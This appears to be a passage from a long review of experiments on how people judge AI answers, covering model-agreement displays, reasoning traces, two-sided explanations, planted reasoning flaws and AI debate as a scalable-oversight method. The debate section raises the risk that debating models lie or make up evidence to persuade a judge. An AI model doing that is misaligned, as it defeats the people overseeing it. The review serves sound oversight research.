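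Half the participants saw only the advice, and the other half also saw the two separate judgements. When the judgements agreed, showing them raised H from 70.8% to 80.0%. But participants also caught fewer errors, which raised F from 62.5% to 75.0%, so discrimination fell from 8.3 to 5.0 points. When the judgements differed, showing them barely changed H (68.8% to 69.4%) or F (53.8% to 53.3%).

Participants were arguably sensible to trust the agreement, since nobody told them it meant nothing and they never found out whether their decisions had been right. Outside an experiment, agreement usually does carry some information. But the two judgements came from the same model, so even in ordinary use a careful person would have given their agreement less weight than that of two independent experts. Nothing in the display helped participants work this out.

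It is more surprising that the used-car participants did not respond to disagreement, since a dissenting adviser had a large effect in Tokyo. In an earlier experiment cited by Mishra and colleagues, Lu, Wang and Yin also found that people relied less on an AI when a second opinion disagreed with it, whether or not the AI was right. The used-car participants may have assumed that the combined advice already took the conflict into account. Mishra and colleagues suggest that they had no reason to treat the disagreement as a warning, because the display did not explain what it meant.

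Mishra and colleagues propose showing the separate judgements only when they conflict. This would remove the reassuring display of agreement, but regular users would soon learn that the judgements agree whenever they aren't shown. Their other proposals, explaining why the judgements differ and telling people how reliable the advice is in those cases, would be useful with any number of models.

### What to print beside the count

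"Three of three models agree" leaves readers to work out how reliable the answer is, and most will assume that the models are independent. The display should show how often the majority has been right after similar votes on questions of the same kind whose answers are now known. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), on using panels of models to predict the results of product tests, similarly recommends measuring how well the judges agree with the truth, as well as with each other, before attaching any meaning to their consensus.

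The record of how often unanimous answers were right has to come from similar questions, because their error rates in *Unanimously Wrong* ranged from 13% to 79% depending on the test. It also needs enough cases. If 90 of 100 past unanimous answers were right, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 83% to 94%, so the display should show both the percentage and the number of cases. It should also show the best single model's accuracy on the same questions. If that model is more accurate than the majority, the reviewer should know which answer it gave.

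An organisation without such a record can still find some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must have made at least one mistake in common, and this is clear even to someone who doesn't know the right answer. In their tests, as many as 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check could prove that at least 11% were. The check misses the error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

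Models' confidence is a poor substitute for a record. In a small comparison of GPT-4.1 and Claude models, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that both gave the same wrong answers to some science questions with high confidence. Showing that confidence beside the votes would have made the wrong answers look more trustworthy.

Along with the record, a reviewer needs to know whether the models answered before seeing one another's answers, whether any of them are versions of the same model, and whether they all used the same source. If three models take an electricity price from the same outdated web page, the reviewer has only one piece of evidence.

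Finally, the display should give the minority's answer and its reason, in a form the reviewer can check. Sasahara and colleagues add that a minority warning about a serious risk should stay visible even if the system presents a single reconciled answer. They also propose an experiment comparing three displays: the separate verdicts, the verdicts with the margin and an estimate of confidence, and a reconciled answer with access to the whole panel. Until someone runs it, there is no direct evidence that a fuller label would help reviewers accept more right answers without accepting more wrong ones.

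The reasons behind a vote matter as much as the count. In the clinic's refrigerator example, the first and last votes were both two to one, but the first favoured the €4,000 model and the last favoured the €4,900 one. A useful note beside the last vote might read: "Two of three models chose the €4,900 refrigerator. After 2–1 votes on similar purchases, the majority was right in 70 of 100 cases. The third model assumed that electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, but the clinic's contract sets the price at 30 cents."

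## Reasoning traces, summaries and two-sided explanations compared

A minority's reason can be a single sentence, like the note about the clinic's contract. A system can also show its reviewer a model's full reasoning trace, a summary of it, or a two-sided explanation that argues for and against the answer. In May 2026, Palod and colleagues at Arizona State University compared these three options in one experiment. By their own figures, people told right answers from wrong ones just as well with the full trace as with the two-sided explanation, though the researchers conclude that only the two-sided explanation improves this ability.

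### Five displays of one answer

Participants were high-school graduates recruited online. Each judged an AI's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Four of the answers were wrong. Most participants could not have solved the problems themselves, and the researchers assumed that nobody looked anything up. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

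DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had produced all the answers. Each participant saw them in one of five displays:

- **Answer only:** the problem and R1's answer.
- **One-sided explanation:** up to 250 words on why the answer was right. DeepSeek V3, another model, wrote this without seeing R1's reasoning, and had to argue for the answer even when it was wrong.
- **Summary:** an account of R1's reasoning trace in fewer than 250 words, written by GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users something similar.
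- **Two-sided explanation:** up to 250 words from DeepSeek V3 on why the answer might be right, and up to 250 on why it might be wrong.
- **Full trace:** R1's reasoning trace, uncut.

All this text came from single models rather than a discussion between models, but multi-model products use similar forms. A synthesiser's justification of its final answer is a one-sided explanation, and adding the minority's objection makes it close to two-sided.

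| Display | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | H − F, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

Each display had 25 participants, which gives about 200 judgements, half of them on right answers and half on wrong ones.

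### The case for the two-sided explanation

Both the two-sided explanation and the summary led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than they did with the answer alone. Palod and colleagues write that only the two-sided explanation did this, but the summary also raised the share of right answers accepted (H) by 5.6 points and lowered the share of wrong answers accepted (F) by 3.2, though these changes were smaller than those from the two-sided explanation. The full trace raised H by 14.6 points and left F almost unchanged. Only the one-sided explanation made people accept more wrong answers.

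The paper defines "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. By that definition, false trust was highest with the answer alone (47.3%), followed by the one-sided explanation (43.9%), the summary (43.6%), the trace (41.9%) and the two-sided explanation (40.9%). The paper nonetheless says that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust.

The two-sided explanation had the lowest F of the five displays. But people who saw it also accepted fewer right answers than people who saw the trace, so they were stricter rather than better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The sensitivity measure d′ was 0.57 for the trace, 0.54 for the two-sided explanation and 0.16 for the answer alone.

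Chance could explain most of the differences between displays. With about 200 judgements per display, the difference in accuracy between two displays has a standard error of about 5 points. For a difference in H − F, the standard error is about 10 points. The two best displays beat the answer alone by less than 15 points on that measure.

In an appendix, Palod and colleagues fit a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between problems. They found no sign of a difference in accuracy between the trace and the two-sided explanation (p = 0.93). Accuracy was higher with the two-sided explanation than with the answer alone (p = 0.032), but the raw difference of 7.3 points has a 95% interval from −2.6 to 17.0. People also accepted more wrong answers with the one-sided explanation than with the two-sided one (p = 0.017). The researchers made 12 such comparisons with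 the two-sided explanation, across accuracy, H and F, and neither the p = 0.032 result nor the p = 0.017 result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 12 comparisons.

A much larger experiment could settle how the displays rank. Researchers would need about 4,200 judgements from more than 500 participants per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in accuracy, such as the one between the summary and the trace. This experiment does show that people who can't check an answer judge it poorly whichever display they read. Even with the two best displays, they accepted about half of the wrong answers.

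### Choosing by the stakes

People accept more answers with the full trace than with the two-sided explanation, so the two suit different situations. Suppose that 900 of a system's 1,000 answers are right, and that reviewers accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment. With the full trace, they catch 46 wrong answers and reject 225 right ones, so review is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 225/46, or about 4.9, times as much harm as rejecting a right one. With the two-sided explanation, they catch 53 wrong answers and reject 291 right ones, which raises the threshold to about 5.5. With the answer alone, the threshold is 7.8.

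Reviewers who see the two-sided explanation instead of the trace reject about 7 more wrong answers and about 66 more right ones. The two-sided explanation is therefore better only if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 9.2 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. But these reviewers still accept 47 wrong answers along with 609 right ones, so if accepting a wrong answer is more than 13 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, rejecting every answer would be better than relying on them.

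| Harm of accepting a wrong answer (rejecting a right one = 1) | Least harmful choice when 90% of answers are right |
| --- | --- |
| Below 4.9 | Accept everything without review |
| 4.9 to 9.2 | Review with the full trace |
| 9.2 to 13 | Review with the two-sided explanation |
| Above 13 | Reject everything |

The other three displays are not the best choice at any level of harm, although the short ones could be if reading time matters enough. These boundaries are rough. Using the most and least favourable ends of the published 95% intervals for H and F moves the first boundary from 4.9 to 2.8 or 8.4. The rates may also change if reviewers know the system is usually right.

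The last row matters most for high-stakes uses. A hospital or bank may add a human reviewer because a wrong answer would be disastrous, but a reviewer who has only the model's own text to go on isn't enough. The reviewer also needs some way to check the answer themselves.

### What the texts contained

Palod and colleagues print all the displays for one problem, an integral with four possible values. R1's answer is correct. Its trace introduces a shortcut for integrals with symmetric limits, raises the question of whether it is always valid, proves it, works through the remaining calculation line by line and checks the conditions again. The summary mentions the shortcut but replaces the rest with "After performing the necessary calculations, we find". Readers of the summary therefore can't check those calculations or see the hesitation over the shortcut, which some might have taken as a warning.

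The answer contains no mistake, so the case against it in the two-sided explanation lists mistakes that somebody might make with such a problem, such as misapplying the shortcut or getting a sign wrong and arriving at another of the four options. DeepSeek V3 had to write a case against every answer, so readers could not judge an answer by whether there was an objection to it. They had to judge how strong the objection was, in a subject they did not know well.

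A dissenting model in a council could have agreed, unlike a model assigned to write the case against. Its objection is still more useful if it is specific. "The clinic's contract sets the price at 30 cents" is more useful than "the electricity price may be out of date", which could be said about any refrigerator recommendation. A designer could tell the model that writes the case against to say so when it finds no specific fault. Readers might then reject fewer right answers over vague objections, though nobody seems to have tested this.

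### People who know the subject

Before each AI answer appeared, participants said whether they knew the solution at once, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. Those who claimed to know it gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The table shows how often each group judged the AI's answer correctly.

| Display | Knew the solution | Might find it | Could not solve it |
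| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |
| Full trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |

People who knew the solution did best with the answer alone, since they only had to compare it with their own. The two longest displays may have led some of them to abandon a correct judgement, but this column is based on very few cases. The 61.5%, for example, is consistent with 8 correct judgements out of 13.

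Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided explanations for people who are not confident that they can solve a problem, which is consistent with the middle column. But among people who could not solve the problem at all, the trace did slightly better than two-sided explanations, with 43.9% of the answers they accepted being wrong, compared with 45.9%.

Based on the first column, it may help to ask expert reviewers for their own answer before showing them the system's, as in the no-advice procedure that Berger and colleagues tested. If the two answers match, an expert may not need to read any reasoning.

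### Feeling helped

After judging each answer, participants also said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached that answer. They said yes most often about the one-sided explanation, which DeepSeek V3 wrote without access to R1's reasoning, and least often about the trace, the only text R1 wrote while working on the problem. Even a trace, however, may not contain what determined the answer.

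Palod and colleagues give the accuracy and the share of accepted answers for each response, which is enough to calculate H and F.

| Display | Found it helpful | H and F when helpful | H and F when not helpful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-sided explanation | 83.0% | 79% and 60% | 50% and 50% |
| Two-sided explanation | 72.4% | 73% and 45% | 52% and 50% |
| Summary | 64.0% | 83% and 71% | 32% and 18% |
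| Full trace | 56.5% | 89% and 84% | 53% and 22% |

When people found the trace helpful, they accepted 55 of 62 right answers and 43 of 51 wrong ones. When they did not, they accepted 20 of 38 right answers and 11 of 49 wrong ones. Nearly all of the trace's value in telling right answers from wrong ones therefore came from cases where readers said it had not helped. With the two-sided explanation, by contrast, people who found it helpful accepted right answers 27 percentage points more often than wrong ones, while the gap was 2 points for people who did not.

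One explanation is that people who can follow a trace take their understanding as proof that the answer is right, whereas people who read a case for and against it still have to decide. But participants rated the text after judging the answer, so the judgement may have influenced the rating rather than the other way round. Someone who had just rejected an answer may have been reluctant to call the reasoning behind it helpful.

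A company that chose its display by asking users what helped them would choose the one-sided explanation, even though people accepted more wrong answers with it than with any other display.

### Flaws that readers miss

R1's wrong answers could contain any number of mistakes, so the Arizona experiment can't show which kinds people notice. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, inserted the mistakes themselves. They showed each of 800 online workers a picture, a short description of a social situation, a step-by-step explanation and an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Each of the 400 situations had two versions of the verdict, one matching the label in a published set of such cases and one contradicting it.

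Some explanations were sound. Others left out a necessary step, contradicted themselves, or mentioned something that was in neither the picture nor the description. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
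| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Step left out | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

When the reasoning was sound, 15.5% of readers still reported an error. That share rose by 54 points when the reasoning contained a contradiction, by 51 when it contained an invented detail, and by only 24 when it left something out. Readers of a contradiction have both statements in front of them, but to notice an omission they have to know what should have been there. An explanation for choosing the more expensive refrigerator could leave out the price of electricity and still read well.

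Readers who missed a flaw trusted the system almost as much as readers of sound explanations (3.12 versus 3.23), while readers who noticed a flaw trusted it less (1.99). Omissions were the flaws most often missed by people who then expressed strong agreement or trust. Park and colleagues give inconsistent figures for how often this happened, reporting 27.5% of cases in the main text and 35% to 42% in an appendix.

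Trust depended more on the verdict than on the reasoning. Self-contradictory reasoning that ended in the expected verdict scored 3.10 for trust, while sound reasoning that ended in the opposite verdict scored 1.97. Across all participants, trust and agreement correlated at 0.82. Relying on the verdict is partly sensible, because participants were asked whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements, and few people would trust one whose verdicts seem wrong to them.

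People's judgments of the reasoning itself are harder to defend. When the verdict matched the label, 4% reported an error in sound reasoning, compared with 27% when it did not. Reports of omissions showed a similar gap, 31% compared with 48%. Readers seem to have looked for faults in arguments for conclusions they disliked, and sometimes found faults that weren't there. Park and colleagues point out that their results do not prove that agreement makes people less attentive. Moral questions also have no agreed right answer, so the effect may be weaker for a question such as which refrigerator costs less.

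A reviewer may accept an incomplete argument because they already favour its conclusion. Before reading the explanation, they could guard against this by listing what the answer should depend on. For the refrigerators, the list would be the purchase prices, the electricity use, the price of electricity and the number of years.

Readers also reported fewer errors when an explanation was worded confidently. The researchers gave each explanation a hedged, neutral or confident tone by changing a few words, such as "might" or "clearly". Readers reported errors in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, although tone did not change their agreement or trust. These averages appear to include explanations without flaws, so a confident tone may have prevented some false alarms as well as hiding real flaws. The effect was strongest for omissions, which is a good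 reason not to let a synthesiser write "clearly" or "without doubt".

### When omissions are easier to find

Omissions are sometimes as easy to notice as other errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. In another cited study, clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. Doctors know what a medical record should contain, but an ordinary reader of a moral argument may assume that a missing step was too obvious to mention. Knowing the subject and having a document to compare with probably both help, but the tasks were too different to tell how much.

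Another model can look for omissions before the reviewer reads anything, if it gets the right instructions. When Park and colleagues asked a model only whether the reasoning contained an error, it found 31% of the omissions and raised a false alarm on 20% of sound explanations. When they gave it definitions of the three kinds of flaw, it found 79% and raised no more false alarms. When they told it to look specifically for a missing premise, it found 90% but also objected to half of the sound explanations. In multi-model deliberation, the models that criticise the others' answers should therefore get a list of the kinds of error to look for. Too much emphasis on one kind would give the reviewer many unfounded objections to read.

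### Rearranging the steps

Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment directly. Three groups have tested whether a clearer layout makes a trace easier to check, with conflicting results.

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 people to find planted errors in six kinds of GPT-5 output. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants identified the faulty step in 95.5% of the flawed texts and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct ones. With the format they liked best, which sets out a plan and then follows it, they identified only 57.1% of the faulty steps and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the correct texts. Each person judged each format only once in this task, so the gap in false alarms probably comes down to about three people, but the gap in errors found is much larger.

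In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had a model divide its solutions to school mathematics problems into self-contained steps, with links showing which steps depended on which. Eighty participants each judged four solutions, two of which were wrong. Participants who saw the new layout rated it more useful and easier to use than the others rated ordinary reasoning. But they judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for those who saw ordinary reasoning, a difference that was not statistically significant. The new solutions were about three times as long because every step repeated the context.

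Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) got better results from new layouts in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. Their 125 participants also checked school mathematics, with nine types of planted error. They detected 73.5% of errors in plain text, 80.6% when they could click through the steps with important numbers in colour, and 85.6% when a diagram showed how each number led to the next. With the diagram, they took 58 seconds per problem instead of 65. But nine in ten explanations in the researchers' collection contained an error, so a layout that only made people more suspicious would have scored well.

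The most likely reason for the conflict is that Zhou and colleagues kept the same reasoning and made it easier to trace each number back to the problem, while the layout Schröppel tested added a lot of text and the plans in the experiment by Lim and colleagues gave readers something extra to check. A system that shows a trace should therefore help the reviewer find where a figure came from, without having a model write more about it.

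Layout can help less with the traces of current reasoning models, which are much longer than the solutions in these experiments. The solutions that Lim and colleagues used averaged about four steps, for problems that an adult could solve unaided. People interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) had tried to find errors in long traces. They complained of length and repetition, and lost track when the model went back to correct itself. Some began with the plan and some with the main assumptions, while one looked for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. Several ended up searching the web or relying on their own knowledge, because they could not tell from the trace whether a step was true.

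## Reading a debate between models

A person who cannot tell whether a step in a model's reasoning is true may still be able to follow an argument about it. In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and attack each other's reasons over several rounds, and then a judge picks a side. These replies distinguish a debate from a two-sided explanation.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Settling one disputed point often takes less skill than solving the whole problem. Suppose a clinic's manager cannot work out what two refrigerators will cost over ten years. Model A argues for the €4,000 one and model B for the €4,900 one. B replies that A used an electricity price of 20 cents in its total, while the price in the clinic's contract is 30 cents. The manager can settle that point by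 reading one line of the contract.

Debate should also give models a reason to be honest. If a model loses whenever its opponent exposes a false claim, training it to win should teach it not to make false claims. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, give the condition for this to work: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The condition fails if the refutation is too long or technical for the judge to follow, because the judge then sees only two confident models contradicting each other. The experiments with human judges described here used human debaters or models not trained to win debates, so they test whether judges can tell who is right, but not whether training makes debaters honest.

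Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes a small game that Irving and his colleagues used to test the idea. Two models had the same picture of the number 5. One argued that it was a 5 and the other that it was a 6, and they took turns revealing pixels to a weaker model. After six rounds, the weaker model named the number correctly 89% of the time, compared with 59% when it saw random pixels. However, the debaters in this game could not make up evidence, as they could in a debate that used words.

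### Early experiments with hidden texts

Several early experiments with human judges used questions about short stories. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues found no benefit from showing judges one argument for each answer in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), or from adding replies in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Their judges could consult the story for a few minutes, so they did not depend on the debaters. Michael and colleagues hid the story and let debaters quote from it, with software marking genuine quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time when skilled human debaters argued, and 74% in consultancy, where a single debater defends an answer that is wrong half the time and the judge may ask questions. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right 78% of the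 time with debate and 80% with consultancy, partly because GPT-4 quoted little and repeated itself. Khan, Hughes and colleagues used a stronger model in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) and selected the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument. Their human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used AI judges on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but it clearly beat the judge answering alone only when the judge could not see the source text. Debate therefore seems to have worked best when skilled debaters showed the judge passages the judge could not otherwise see.

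### Six hundred words about unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used scientific and technical facts that few people know, which is a less artificial way to make a judge ignorant than hiding a story. For example, one statement said that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other said that it paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. The first statement is true. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in three turns of at most 100 words, so a judge read up to about 600 words, which takes two or three minutes.

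The researchers recruited about 690 people online for five versions of the experiment and kept 507 responses after exclusions. Participants first said what they believed about the general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. The researchers kept the numbers of participants with right and wrong general beliefs roughly equal. Participants then chose between the two specific statements, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and chose again. The researchers told them not to look anything up.

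| Format and general belief | People | Right before | Right after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate, right belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, wrong belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, everyone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, right belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy, wrong belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy, everyone | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate raised this group's score from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). But there were only two options, so guessing would be right half the time. With 92 people, the final score has a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 67%, which includes 50%, so the group was not clearly better than guessing even after the debate.

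The starting score was low partly because of the study's design. Half the sample held a wrong general belief, and only a fifth of those people chose the right statement at first. Because the group began below 50%, guessing again could account for some of the improvement. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because after a debate 35% of people who had begun with the wrong statement switched, compared with 11% of those who had begun with the right one. After consultancy, the figures were 41% and 44%, so switching was common but no more likely among those who had begun with the wrong statement.

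Consultancy still raised people's confidence more than debate did. On a scale of 0 to 100, their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 with consultancy and from 58 to 68 with debate. Among people who rated their confidence at 75 or more after a debate, 74% were right, compared with 61% of everyone in the groups that Carro and colleagues pooled for this analysis. A reviewer who is allowed to send an answer back when unsure could therefore do better than the overall figures suggest.

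Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same general topic. They were right 58.4% of the time (interval 49% to 67%), which was not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues take the result as a sign that the benefit carries over. The experiment is too small to show that, although someone who learns from a debate that Concorde flew passengers may well answer other questions about supersonic aircraft better.

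### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also calculated how panels would have done. For the analysis only, they sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and weighted each person's vote by confidence. The groups' verdicts were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it (p = .028). With a simple majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, so weighting by confidence produced only two more right verdicts out of 72.

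Taking the majority of three votes helped about as much as Condorcet's theorem would predict. In the experiments the groups came from, individuals were right about 59% of the time after reading a debate. If three such people err independently, their majority is right about 63% of the time. Panels gain more when each member is more accurate. When Khan and colleagues pooled up to six judgements of the same question, accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. With any panel, the organisation pays for several people's time instead of one person's.

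Discussion did not clearly improve people's verdicts. In one version of the experiment, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading the debate, although the increase was not significant after correction, and was 62.2% after the discussion. In another version, each person talked with two AI models instead, and accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance. An organisation with three reviewers might as well collect their verdicts separately, without a meeting.

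Among AI judges, discussion could suppress right answers. Carro and colleagues built panels from three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed each copy to start from a right or wrong general belief. Judges with the right belief who were in the minority gave up a right answer during discussion in 25.8% of cases, while minority judges with the wrong belief adopted the right answer in only 17.7%. In panels of different models with different personas, minority judges gave up a right answer in 18.7% of cases and adopted one in 25.8%. The contrast between the two kinds of panel was statistically clear only with seven judges, and nothing similar is known about the human groups. Still, if copies of one model discuss a question and the reviewer sees only their final consensus, the reviewer may not learn that a minority started with the right answer. Seeing the votes from before and after the discussion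 would show whether judges had changed their answers.

### Claims about COVID-19

People may be harder to persuade on subjects they already care about. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These participants judged claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. In debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued over three rounds, citing sources the researchers had supplied, and the judge could ask questions in every round. In consultancy, a single copy argued for one position, which was right about half the time. Each format ran for 448 sessions of about 11 minutes.

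Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%, which the paper reports as a loss of 1.3 points because of rounding. Final accuracy was about 10 points higher with debate than with consultancy, a significant difference.

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. The abstract reports improvements of 15.2 points for the mainstream group and 4.7 for sceptics, but these figures are the gaps between final scores after debate and after consultancy. The 4.7-point gap was not significant. The two figures differ because consultancy lowered the mainstream group's accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% and raised the sceptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%. When people with mainstream views began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 39.5% kept it, compared with 60.9% of sceptics.

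In the published counts, judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in 183 of the 218 sessions where it was right (84%) and in 144 of the 230 where it was wrong (63%). A debate has no single answer to accept, but if one of its two positions is chosen at random to count as the system's answer, H is the judges' accuracy and F is their error rate.

| Format | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | H − F, in points |
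| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| Debate | 70% | 30% | 40 |

Debate nearly doubled judges' discrimination between right and wrong answers, but they would also have rejected more right ones. This matters because real systems are usually right more than half the time. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 answers are right and judges reject right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Reviewers would make the correct decision about 79% of the time after consultancy, but only 70% after debate. Debate would help them catch 70 of the 100 wrong answers, up from 37 with consultancy, but they would also reject about 269 right ones, up from 145. Accepting every answer would be better than either kind of review unless accepting a wrong answer did at least nearly four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, in which case debate would be the best choice.

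Judges also estimated their chances of being right more accurately after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if they were right and 0 if they were wrong. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so after hearing a single consultant they would have scored better by always saying 50%.

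### When the reviewer knows what the system thinks

Debate may compare less favorably with a good AI system than with a consultant who is wrong half the time. In Carro's experiment, Gemini 3 Flash chose the right statement 93% of the time before reading any argument, while people chose it 58% of the time after a debate. A person who copied Gemini's answers would have been right far more often, but would have caught none of its mistakes.

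A fairer comparison is open consultancy, where the model argues for the answer it favours. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used it as their baseline in *Confirmation bias*. They asked 192 people four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants chatted with GPT-3.5, which answered three of every four questions correctly. They knew that it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read an AI-written argument for each of the two possible answers, much like a debate with a single round.

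People who read the two arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who did not and 75% for the model alone. The researchers found no significant overall benefit from reading the arguments. But with about 384 judgements in each group, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 2 or 3 percentage points to a gain of about 10, so the experiment does not rule out a useful improvement.

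Reading both sides did make people significantly more accurate when the model was wrong (p < .001), and the researchers found no matching loss when it was right. They had not planned this analysis in advance, which makes it weaker evidence. But Kenton and colleagues saw something similar with AI judges when one debater could choose its side. Compared with judging a lone consultant, the judges were much better at rejecting a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one. Reading both sides may therefore be most useful for lowering F.

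Recchia and colleagues' second experiment shows how strongly seeing an answer can influence a reviewer. They paid 106 freelancers to judge 48 questions each. Participants saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to look into. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. On average, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that participants treated support for any part of the answer as support for its conclusion.

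Ten other people did the same research without seeing an AI answer, and they were right 73% of the time. Two of them did better than all 106 people who had seen one, and two did worse than almost all of the 106. Ten people are too few to show that hiding the answer is better, but a system could let the reviewer read the debate before revealing which side the models favour.

An earlier, more hopeful study, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), found that people who chatted with an unreliable model did better than either the model or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Successful participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the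 rest, which works only while people know things that the model does not.

In July 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published method that had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a current frontier model. Neither Rahman's experiment nor Carro's tested open consultancy, because the consultants in both argued for assigned answers instead of choosing their own. It remains unknown whether a reviewer who reads a debate judges a good system's answer better than one who reads only the system's own case for it.

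### How much of a debate to read

Nobody appears to have shown some people part of a debate and others all of it, then compared their judgements. The debates in existing experiments vary in length, but the experiments also differ in almost everything else.

| Experiment | What judges read | What they could check | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parrish and colleagues | One argument and one reply for each side | The story, for a few minutes | 72% |
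| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 2.7 rounds on average, roughly 600 words | Quotations marked as genuine | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Three rounds, up to 900 words | Quotations marked as genuine | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Three rounds, with the judge's questions | Cited sources | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Three rounds, up to 600 words | Nothing | 58% |

Michael's judges and Carro's read about the same number of words, yet their accuracy differed by 26 points. Genuine quotations probably explain part of the gap. The questions, the debaters' skill and the wrong beliefs that half of Carro's participants started with might also explain part of it.

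Khan and colleagues tested length most directly, in a pilot with 578 human judgements. Each argument had 80 to 110 words in one condition and 300 to 350 in the other, so a three-round debate had about 500 to 650 words or 1,800 to 2,100. Across all the pilots and the main experiment, accuracy in debates where the judge asked no questions stayed between 86% and 92%, so tripling the length probably changed accuracy by no more than about 6 points. The pilot was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably.

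Length does not explain why debate beat consultancy, either. Khan and colleagues later gave the lone consultant twice as many words per turn as each debater, so judges read the same amount in both formats, and debate still did better. In Michael's experiment, debates between people were 68% as long as consultancies and led to more right answers.

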